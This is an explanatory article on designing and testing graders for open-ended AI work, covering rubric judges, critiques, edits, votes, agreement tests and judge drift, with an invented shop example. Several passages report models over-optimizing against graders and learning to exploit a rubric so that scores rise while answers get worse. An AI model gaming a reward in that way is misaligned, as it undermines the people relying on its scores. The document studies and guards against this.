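In 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described a grader for website designs that combined criteria with examples. The engineer thought that "Is this design beautiful?" was hard to answer consistently, and asked instead whether a design followed a set of principles. There were four criteria:

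- **Design quality:** the colours, lettering, layout and images form a coherent whole with a mood of its own.
- **Originality:** the design shows deliberate choices instead of templates and typical AI habits, such as purple gradients over white cards.
- **Craft:** the spacing, contrast and other technical basics are sound.
- **Functionality:** users can find what they need and complete tasks without guessing.

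Claude already did well on craft and functionality, so the engineer gave more weight to design quality and originality, the two criteria an ordinary person would find hardest to apply consistently. To show the judge what these criteria meant, the engineer added example designs with detailed score breakdowns. The examples brought the judge's scores closer to the engineer's preferences and reduced drift between rounds.

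One copy of Claude built a web page, and another opened it in a browser, scored it on four criteria and wrote a critique. The first copy then improved the page or started again in a different style. The process ran for 5 to 15 rounds and could take four hours. For a Dutch art museum, the ninth version was a polished dark page, much as the engineer had expected. In the tenth round, Claude discarded it and built a three-dimensional room with paintings on the walls and doorways leading to other galleries. Nothing like this was in the criteria, but the grading loop allowed it.

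The evidence is one engineer's impressions, with no blind comparison. Scores generally rose from round to round, yet the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one, so the judge had only partly learned the engineer's taste. Keeping every version and letting a person choose would be sensible.

The criteria also affected the designs directly, because they were visible to the copy of Claude that built the pages. Even its first attempts, before the judge had scored anything, were better than pages made without the criteria. But the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" made the designs look more alike, because Claude treated it partly as a style rather than just the standard the engineer had intended.

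### Revising criteria until expert work wins

The engineer at Anthropic had to choose the criteria and score the examples. Researchers at Meta instead tried to derive the criteria from existing good writing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes their method, reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics (RL-XAR), in full.

Comparing pairs of outputs does not correct for a judge's poor taste. The researchers first tested ordinary model judges. They removed one section, such as the introduction, from a published computer science paper and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. The judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, compared the two versions and preferred the model's in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When the judges used rubrics generated with a prompt that GPT-5.6 had written, the model's version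 scored higher every time.

The rubrics were mostly checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results. A model that squeezed the whole paper into its introduction met more items than an author who had deliberately left things out. Li and colleagues corrected this in five steps:

1. They collected passages by good writers and had a model write a competing version of each.
2. A model wrote a rubric for each passage, following a general instruction, and a judge scored both versions.
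3. Another model saw where the human version had lost and revised the general instruction.
4. They repeated the second and third steps several times and kept the instruction that put the human versions furthest ahead.
5. They trained a writing model with the new rubrics as the reward. For papers, they then started again with the improved model.

In a trial on 13 papers, a revised instruction produced rubrics that gave credit for selecting what mattered, writing economically and keeping to the purpose of the section. On the five papers not used to revise the instruction, the human sections went from scoring 4.2 points below the model's to scoring as much as 2.76 points above them.

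Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, on three kinds of writing. For stories, the model had to continue a novel from the middle of a scene. For Wikipedia, it received only an article's title and a section heading. GPT-5.6 graded the results on a scale where the human original scores 10.

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
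| Paper sections | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Story continuations | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

For papers, the researchers wrote three sets of rubrics, trained on two, and reported each model's lowest score. On the third set, kept for testing, training raised the model's score from 8.4 to 9.6, which tied with Claude Opus 5.5. So the improvement on papers wasn't limited to the rubrics used in training, but the model's lead over other models may have been. The story and Wikipedia scores are weaker evidence because they come from the kind of rubric the model had trained on.

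A rubric that puts experts ahead of one model may not put them ahead of another. The second set of paper rubrics targeted the faults Qwen still had after its first round of training. GPT-5.6 scored 11.5 on that set, better than the human authors, presumably because it didn't share Qwen's faults.

The revision process may also pick up signs of human authorship instead of signs of quality. Li and colleagues checked this with papers they had sorted by writing quality. On the revised rubrics, the human sections outscored GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points in the best-written papers, 0.95 in the middle group and 0.37 in the worst. The lead grows with writing quality, so the rubrics seem to measure quality to some extent. But the human sections scored higher even in the worst-written papers, so the rubrics may still give some credit for sounding human.

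The revised criteria also needed a capable judge. When Qwen3.5-27B applied them, it rated a model's stories and Wikipedia sections above human-written ones, while three stronger judges rated the human-written ones higher. Li and colleagues partly blame the weak Wikipedia result on the judge they used in training. The task may also have been too hard for the writing model, which had to supply all the facts itself.

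Counting the words in each sentence revealed a change in the stories that the rubric had missed. Training had lengthened the average sentence from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human originals. The researchers then added a reward, calculated by a program, for matching the human text in features such as sentence length and punctuation. The average fell to 20 words, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

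People have done much less of the testing than models have. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model to the untrained one in 16 of 18 comparisons on sections of their own papers and 19 of 20 on stories. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that Jason Weston of Meta claimed in September to have "solved the AI slop problem" based on these 38 judgements. The judgements are good evidence that training improved this model. But the researchers knew the untrained model's habits and may have recognised its writing. They also did not compare the trained model with human writers or with the best other models.

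### Learning from written critiques

A magazine editor who rejects a story usually returns it with a few comments. Comments like these could train a grader, and *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tests how few are needed.

They couldn't afford to test this with people, so they used a strong model as the expert. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote critiques of 1,000-word stories by the much smaller Qwen3-8B and scored each story out of 100. In the other, Claude Opus 4.5 did the same for Claude Haiku 4.5's plans for experiments in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Ye and Benton first trained each small model directly on the expert's scores, which raised the story scores by 39 points. They then measured how much of this gain the model could achieve when a cheaper grader supplied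 the rewards:

share of gain = (score after training − score before) / (score after training on the expert − score before)

The grader that learned from the expert model was a copy of the same small model. In the rubric version, the expert read ten examples and wrote a grading rubric. In the fine-tuning version, the small model trained on thousands of the expert's critiques until it could write similar ones. In both versions, the researchers gave the grader new critiques as training went on so that it could catch new faults.

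| How the small model graded | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| With the expert's ordinary grading prompt | 8% | 39% |
| With rubrics | Up to 35% | About 35% |
| After fine-tuning on full critiques | 80% to 100% | 100% |

On the stories, 35% of the gain is about 14 points and 80% is about 31. Most of the rubrics' benefit came in the first round, and later revisions hardly helped. On the research plans, the rubrics were no better than the ordinary prompt. The rubric gave the small model better instructions, while fine-tuning changed how it judged.

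The comments in the critiques mattered more than the scores. Ye and Benton trained another grader only to predict the expert's score for each story. In every round, the writing model began to over-optimize against this grader within 200 training steps, while the grader trained on full critiques resisted this for much longer. A grader trained on the comments alone did just as well as one trained on both comments and scores, so editors might be able to train a grader without scoring any stories.

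Scored examples in the prompt were a poor substitute for fine-tuning. When every task used the same few examples, the writing model over-optimized even faster than it did against rubrics. Using different examples for each story topic recovered about 35% of the gain, but the same approach didn't help with the research plans. The Anthropic engineer's examples only had to guide a judge through 15 rounds of one design, which is much easier than guiding one through hundreds of training steps.

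Critiques take far more time to write than a rubric. The paper's figures imply that fine-tuning needed roughly 7,500 critiques to recover 80% of the gain on stories. If an editor spent ten minutes on each, they would take 1,250 hours.

The results may also overstate how well the method would work with human experts. Opus 4.1 wrote out its reasoning about a story before choosing a score, so the critique probably contained much of what the score depended on. If Polanyi is right, a human editor knows things they can't put into words, and a grader trained on the editor's comments would miss them. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice and measured success by the expert model's scores. No human readers judged the stories.

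### Learning from edits

Editors correct text in their ordinary work, and each correction shows that they prefer one version to another. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used such corrections to train a grader. They took 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, making about eight changes in each. The collection also included a score from 1 to 10 for each version. They trained a small language model on 1,000 of these pairs to give the edited version the higher score.

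The researchers tested it on pairs of texts from five collections for which people had already chosen the better text. The table shows how often each of three graders, including Pangram, the program that detects AI text, agreed with the people's choice.

| Pairs of texts | Trained on edits | Pangram | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts and AI texts | 99.8% | 100% | 7.5% |
| Longer texts, some of them by AI | 80.6% | 72.6% | 56.2% |
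| AI paragraphs and edited versions | 72.6% | 56.5% | 37.8% |
| Award-winning authors and students imitating them | 67.3% | 47.3% | 47.7% |
| Chatbot answers chosen by the public | 51.0% | 48.4% | 55.4% |
| Average | 74.3% | 65.0% | 40.9% |

The average of 74.3% overstates the grader's ability to judge writing. In the first row, the human text was nearly always the better one, so a program that only recognises AI text could get nearly every pair right. Without that row, the edit-trained grader averages 68% and Pangram 56%. The grader's 67.3% on pairs in which people wrote both texts is more convincing, because recognising AI text couldn't help there.

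The grader predicted the public's choices no better than chance. The votes may be noisy, since no system in the study got more than 60% of them right. Another possible explanation is that professional editors and the public want different things.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also used the grader to improve new text. For each of 100 drafts, a model produced 20 edited versions, and the grader chose the best. Nine professional writers then ranked the grader's choice, a randomly chosen edit and the original draft. The grader's choice had the best average rank, at 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft.

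The scores predicted a writer's preference more reliably when they were further apart. A writer preferred the higher-scoring of two versions only 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point of each other, but 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart. A developer could use the grader when the scores are far apart and send the close cases to an editor.

Edits mostly teach a grader what is wrong with AI prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their grader didn't fully learn to reward better human writing. For a later analysis, they added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors with a score of 10 and 80 published paragraphs by writing students with a score of 7.5. They based these scores on who wrote each paragraph instead of grading the paragraphs individually. They also used the grader only to choose among 20 versions. A long training run that used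 it as the reward would optimize against it much more heavily, and a model might learn to avoid the faults that editors usually correct without writing anything worth reading.

### Learning from votes

Votes are the cheapest source of preferences because readers cast them without being paid. *LitBench* takes its labels from a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to a prompt and vote for the ones they like.

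A raw vote count is a poor measure even of popularity, because a story that appears early has longer to collect votes. The researchers therefore used only pairs in which the winning story had appeared later. They also required at least ten votes for each story and a clear difference between their vote counts. The winning story was still the longer one in 65% of the pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

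This cleaning mattered more than the amount of data. A small model trained on more than a million pairs without the correction for length levelled off at 70% accuracy and usually chose the longer story. The best models trained on the 43,827 cleaned pairs reached 78%, five points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without such training.

When *LitBench* trained models to explain their choice before making it, accuracy fell to 72%. Ye and Benton found that written reasons helped, but those reasons came from the same expert that gave the scores. In *LitBench*, GPT-4.1 wrote the explanations, so it had to guess why thousands of strangers had voted as they did. A model trained on wrong guesses may judge worse than one trained on the votes alone.

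The researchers read 50 pairs and found that the winners often had a surprising twist, a clever joke or a play on words. A site that publishes light fiction could use a grader trained on such votes, but at a literary magazine the same grader would reflect other people's taste instead of the editors'.

### Grading by results

Some judgements have observable consequences. A scientist who chooses between two experiments may later find out which one answered the question, and then a grader needn't guess whose choice was better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) applies this idea to choosing experiments.

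The results can also come from past research. Li and colleagues describe a test called Graveyard Bench, which an AI agent built under human direction. It uses records of research that failed, including medical practices that later trials overturned and psychological effects that other laboratories couldn't reproduce. A model proposes a research idea, and its score depends on whether the records show that the idea has already failed. A rubric for "good research ideas" would require an expert to judge each proposal, whereas this test needs experts mainly to choose reliable records. But a model may score well because it has read about the failures, even if it couldn't have predicted them. New experiments test foresight better, though they take time and money.

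Results are a poor measure of quality when they depend heavily on other things. Yang and colleagues considered using court decisions to judge which legal brief was better, but rejected the idea. The facts or the law can decide a case however good the brief is, so a grader that predicted the winner might only be judging the strength of the case. Comparing two briefs for the same side of the same case would be fairer, but a court normally sees only one.

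It can also be easy to get the desired result in the wrong way. Li and colleagues had AI agents write tests for other AI systems, and measured a test's difficulty by how badly those systems did. But impossible questions and mistakes in the answer key also lower scores, so the researchers accepted a test only if a worked solution passed it and model judges found it valid, correct, feasible and useful.

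## How to test whether a rubric is enough for a task

Rubrics are usually the cheapest way to grade open-ended work, so a team will want to know whether one is good enough before paying for thousands of comparisons or critiques. The team can largely find out by running a trial with 50 outputs, four people and a model judge.

### Before the trial

Some criteria don't need a model or a person at all. Anthropic compares three kinds of grader:

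| Grader | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Fast, cheap, same result every time | Rejects good answers in an unexpected form |
| Model | Copes with open-ended tasks and nuance | Varies between runs, needs checking against people |
| Person | Supplies the standard for the other two | Slow and expensive |

It recommends using programs where possible, models where necessary, and people to check the results. At the kettle shop, for example, a program can compare the refund in the email with the price in the order record.

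The team should also make sure the task is sound. Anthropic requires that two experts would reach the same verdict. It also recommends writing a reference answer that passes every grader and making the task description clear about everything the graders check. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored only 42% on a test called CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". Its score rose to 95% after researchers fixed such faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup.

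### The procedure

1. **Collect 50 outputs.** They should come from several models and range from poor to excellent, with the names of the models hidden. A fault that occurs in 2% of outputs has a 36% chance of being absent from a random 50, so the team should add some examples of rare but serious faults.
2. **Have two experts rank the outputs without the rubric.** Each expert repeatedly chooses the better of two outputs. If every output appears in ten pairs, that takes 250 choices. Each expert also sees about 20 pairs a second time, to measure how often they repeat their own choice.
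3. **Have everyone mark the outputs with the rubric.** Two lay graders, the two experts and the model judge work separately from the same material.
4. **Measure agreement on each criterion**, using kappa as well as percent agreement. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of 21 model judges, correcting for chance lowered agreement by 33 to 41 percentage points.
5. **Compare the rubric scores with the experts' rankings**, using rank correlation. The correlation between the two experts' rankings is the figure to compare this with.

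The experts rank the outputs before using the rubric because a shared rubric can create agreement by itself. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had three model judges score pieces of writing. When each judge wrote its own rubric, their scores hardly agreed (a correlation of about 0.24). Giving them only the same five headings, such as "style" and "structure", produced 62% of the agreement they reached with a fully shared rubric. Experts who have just used a rubric may likewise rank the outputs by its headings.

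### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A shop tests a four-item rubric on 50 replies to complaints about faulty goods. The experts are two experienced support managers, and the table shows the average kappa for each pairing.

| Criterion | Lay graders with each other | Managers with each other | Lay graders with managers | Model with managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says what the shop will do and when | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
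| Does not ask for information already given | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Offers the right remedy | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Shows sympathy | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The top two criteria are fine. One lay grader passed 44 of the 50 replies on the third criterion, one manager passed 30, and they agreed on 32. The managers knew that the shop gives a full refund within 30 days of purchase and a replacement after that. The lay graders and the model didn't have this information, so they passed almost any reply that offered something. The shop rewrites the criterion as "offers a full refund if the customer bought the item in the last 30 days, and a replacement otherwise", and adds the purchase date to the material.

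Even the managers disagree about whether a reply "shows sympathy." The owner decides that mentioning the particular fault the customer described is what matters, and makes that the criterion.

The managers' rankings correlate with each other at 0.78, but the model's rubric scores correlate with those rankings at only 0.41 on average. Some of the shortfall comes from ties, since four equally weighted items allow only five different totals. The shop had fitted its changes to the old replies, so it tests the revised rubric on 50 new ones, and the correlation rises to 0.60.

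The managers then read the replies on which their rankings and the rubric differed most. They find they preferred replies that gave the remedy in the first sentence and marked down replies that ignored a customer's second question. With criteria for both added to the rubric, the correlation on a third set of 50 replies is 0.71. That is close enough to 0.78 for the shop to let the model grade routine replies.

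### What the patterns mean

| Result | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| All graders agree, and their scores match the experts' rankings | The criteria cover what matters and anyone can check them | Use the model |
| Lay graders agree with each other but not with the experts | The criteria leave out knowledge that the experts have | Write the knowledge into the criteria and test again |
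| All graders agree, but their scores don't match the experts' rankings | The rubric is reliable but not valid | Look for missing criteria, or have people compare outputs |
| The experts rank the outputs differently | They have different tastes, or the outputs are too similar to rank | Decide whose taste the score should represent |

**All graders agree.** *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, comes close to this result. On 101 tasks, GPT-4.1 and experts agreed on whether answers met the criteria with a kappa of 0.605, compared with 0.589 between two experts. These figures support using the model to apply the rubric, but they can't show whether experts working without the rubric would have ranked the answers in the same order.

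Lay graders miss things that experts see, but a model doesn't necessarily make the same mistakes. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares crowdworkers' and models' ratings of summaries with experts' ratings. On consistency, the crowdworkers' agreement with the experts was −0.35, worse than chance, while that of the small model Gemma 3 was 0.65. In such a case, the team can use the model even though lay graders fail, but the grades then depend on knowledge that is in the model and missing from the criteria. Writing that knowledge into the criteria is safer, because the model may lack the facts needed for the next question.

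A second model can't replace the experts in the trial. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), one model judge compared pairs of replies to hateful posts. Its average agreement (kappa) was 0.39 with eleven other models but 0.107 with experts. *LitReview Arena* (2026) reports that two models agreed with each other more than 70% of the time even on qualities where they often disagreed with experts, and suggests that both favoured polished prose.

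**The scores agree but don't measure quality.** Song and colleagues describe a business plan for selling after-school tutoring in China, which banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021. Claude 4.5 Opus gave the plan 9.3 out of 10 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9, praising its professional tone and confident forecasts. When the researchers told the models to recall relevant facts before writing their criteria, Claude lowered its score to 6.5, but Gemini still gave 9.9. An expert ranking the plans without a rubric would probably have put this one near the bottom, and the mismatch would have led the team to the missing criterion, whether the business was legal.

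If the experts disagree, the repeated pairs help explain why. If each expert usually repeats their own choices but the two differ, they probably have different standards, and the shop's owner can choose one manager's standard. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats such disagreement as part of what researchers should study, instead of an error to remove. If the experts often reverse their own choices, the outputs may be too close in quality to rank, and choosing one expert's taste won't help.

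### Whether the model can replace a grader

There is no fixed kappa at which a model becomes good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test of whether a model represents a group of graders about as well as one of its members does:

1. Leave out one grader. For each output, measure how closely that grader's mark and the model's mark agree with the marks of the remaining graders.
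2. Calculate the share of outputs on which the model did at least as well as the grader (ρ_model), and the share on which the grader did at least as well as the model (ρ_human). Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether ρ_model is greater than ρ_human − ε, where ε is an allowance for the lower cost of the model.
4. Repeat this for every grader, with a correction for making several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

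The test statistic is

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

where d is ρ_human − ρ_model, s is the standard deviation of the difference across outputs, and n is the number of outputs. Suppose that a model does better than one expert on 5 of 50 outputs, worse on 7 and equally well on 38. Then ρ_human is 0.90, ρ_model is 0.86 and d is 0.04. To win at the usual 5% level, before the correction, the model needs a t below about −1.68. With an ε of 0.2, t is −2.29 and the model wins. With an ε of 0.1, t is −0.86 and it doesn't.

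Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled graders such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The same marks could therefore justify replacing an expert but not a crowdworker. A larger ε for experts is reasonable when their cost is the main concern, but a hospital might choose a small ε because mistakes are also a serious concern. Calderon and colleagues accept any value the team can justify.

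The test needs at least three graders and 30 outputs, and 50 to 100 outputs are usually enough. The shop would have to find a third manager or use the variant for a single expert, which takes the owner's marks as the standard and compares how closely the model and the lay graders match them. Testing each criterion separately is also worthwhile. In one set of skin images, every model that could read images passed the test on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape.

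*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a newer version that doesn't require the same people to grade every output. It repeatedly draws three human marks for each output, replaces one with the model's mark, and measures how much the agreement changes. The model passes if the test can rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%. In 201 pairings of a model with a dataset, models passed 35% of the time with a standard prompt and 47% with the best prompt for each. Results varied greatly by task, with every model passing on restaurant reviews and none on persuasiveness.

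On one set of images with known correct answers, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But when people hardly agree with each other, even a model that answers at random can pass. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2 on a scale similar to kappa.

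An average can also hide outputs on which people disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 400 notes programmers had written about changes to their code. Six people had rated each note from 0 to 4, and their ratings differed by at least two points on nearly half of the notes. The paper recommends grouping outputs by how much people agree, then comparing the model judge with a left-out person in each group. In the same comparison across all the outputs, the best model judges from three earlier studies did worse than people.

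Models can look better than people when they are compared only on disputed outputs. This may be misleading, because choosing outputs on which certain people disagree guarantees that those people will agree poorly. When He and colleagues replaced the model with a person whose disagreements had not been used to choose the outputs, that person sometimes seemed to beat the others too.

A model can pass all these tests while applying a bad rubric, because the tests only compare its marks with people's marks. If everyone used the ten-item story rubric, the model could pass easily and still give full marks to the story about Maria's clock, so the trial also needs rankings made without the rubric.

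### Two checks that averages hide

**Does the rubric separate outputs that are all good?** A high correlation over 50 varied outputs may only mean that the rubric separates terrible replies from decent ones. To check this, the team collects at least 20 more outputs that an expert would accept, and repeats the ranking and marking. Suppose the managers' rankings of 20 good replies have a correlation of 0.52 with each other but only 0.08 with the rubric scores. The shop can still use the rubric to reject bad replies, but not to choose between two strong models.

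Song and colleagues' three judges ranked 32 models almost identically (correlation 0.99), but their scores for individual outputs correlated at only 0.72. The judges also tended to agree less about the outputs of better models. A rubric may therefore be reliable enough to rank models by their average scores but too unreliable to reward single outputs in training.

If the experts can't separate the good outputs either, there may be no difference to measure. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) suggests redesigning the rubric and checking whether the gap between models grows. In a role-play test, a new rubric widened the gap from 26% to 30% of the scale. But a wider gap doesn't prove that the better model is ahead, so the experts' rankings are stronger evidence.

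*Rubricon* recommends leaving out basic criteria that every existing model would meet, but the shop may want to keep them in a separate test. Anthropic advises keeping tests that models nearly always pass, because a falling score is a sign that something has broken.

**Does the rubric still agree with experts after a model trains on it?** The 50 outputs in the trial came from models that hadn't been trained on the rubric. Before a long training run, the team should do a short one, then have experts compare outputs from before and after it without seeing the rubric or the models' names. If the newer output scores higher on the rubric in 18 of 20 pairs but the experts prefer the older one in 16, the model has learned to exploit the rubric.

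This check matters because the rubric score can improve while the answers get worse. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, judges with the rubric preferred the trained medical model, while judges without it preferred the untrained one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same conflict in medical consultations. Training raised the score for covering the required content by 5 points but lowered the score for appropriateness, which the reward did not include, by 28 points. The trained model also wrote four times as much.

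The result depended on the task. In the same study, judges without a rubric preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing. A team therefore can't assume that a rubric will fail in training, or that a rubric that worked in training on one task will work on another.

A team that can't afford a training run could give a model the rubric and ask it to write the highest-scoring reply it can. This check costs almost nothing, but it is weaker because training can find tricks that a model wouldn't produce in one attempt.

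### Sample size and cost

Fifty outputs are enough to find large problems but not to measure small differences. If two graders agree on 45 of 50 outputs, their true agreement could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. The shop's final correlation of 0.71 could reflect a true value between about 0.53 and 0.83. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 tasks a good start because early changes to a system tend to have large effects. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 outputs were often enough for their test.

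For short emails, each expert might need two hours for the comparisons and another two for the rubric. Longer work takes more time. At the median speeds of the lawyers in JudgmentBench, 250 comparisons would take about eight hours and marking 50 answers about four. In *LexRubric* (2026), having three legal experts mark 50 answers with a rubric cost about $221. Grading one PaperBench attempt takes an expert tens of hours, so a trial with 50 attempts is unrealistic and the team would have to use only a few.

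Two experts can save time by both marking some of the outputs and splitting the rest. In *iRULER* (2026), two English tutors both marked the same 24 essays and divided another 72 between them, so each marked 60 essays instead of 96. This makes the measure of how well they agree less precise, because it is based on only 24 essays.

### When to test again

The team should repeat part of the trial whenever the judge changes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of several models scored research proposals. The new version of Qwen was more lenient, so newer judges aren't always stricter. After one update to Mistral-Small, the judge gave the same score to 93% of the proposals, although it still wrote specific comments on each one. The update also replaced more than half of the proposals in the judge's top 30%.

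Zhang and Yang recommend keeping a fixed set of at least 24 outputs, including some that are clearly good and some that are clearly flawed, and having both versions score it several times. About 200 requests are enough. The results suggest what to do:

- If more than half of the outputs get the same score, or the judge barely separates good outputs from flawed ones, don't use the new judge.
- If the order changes more than it does when one version scores the outputs twice, keep the old judge or regrade everything with the new one.
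- If the scores have only moved up or down, adjust them.

Zhang and Yang set the exact thresholds after seeing most of their data. They then applied the same rule when the judge changed from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The rule indicated that the new judge was usable but stricter, and a larger regrading confirmed this.

*Who Drifted* (2026) adds human marks to a fixed set of outputs. Neither the outputs nor the marks change, so any shift in the gap between the human marks and the judge's scores must come from the judge. But a fixed set can't reveal problems that arise when the cases change. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that such a change can reduce a judge's agreement with people even if the judge stays the same. For example, if the kettle shop starts selling coffee machines, customers may ask about repairs and spare parts, which the rubric doesn't cover.

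The shop therefore also needs fresh outputs. The managers could mark 20 or 30 recent replies every few months and after any change in the shop's products or policies. They should also repeat the ranking without the rubric when a better model starts writing the replies, because most of its replies may meet every criterion.
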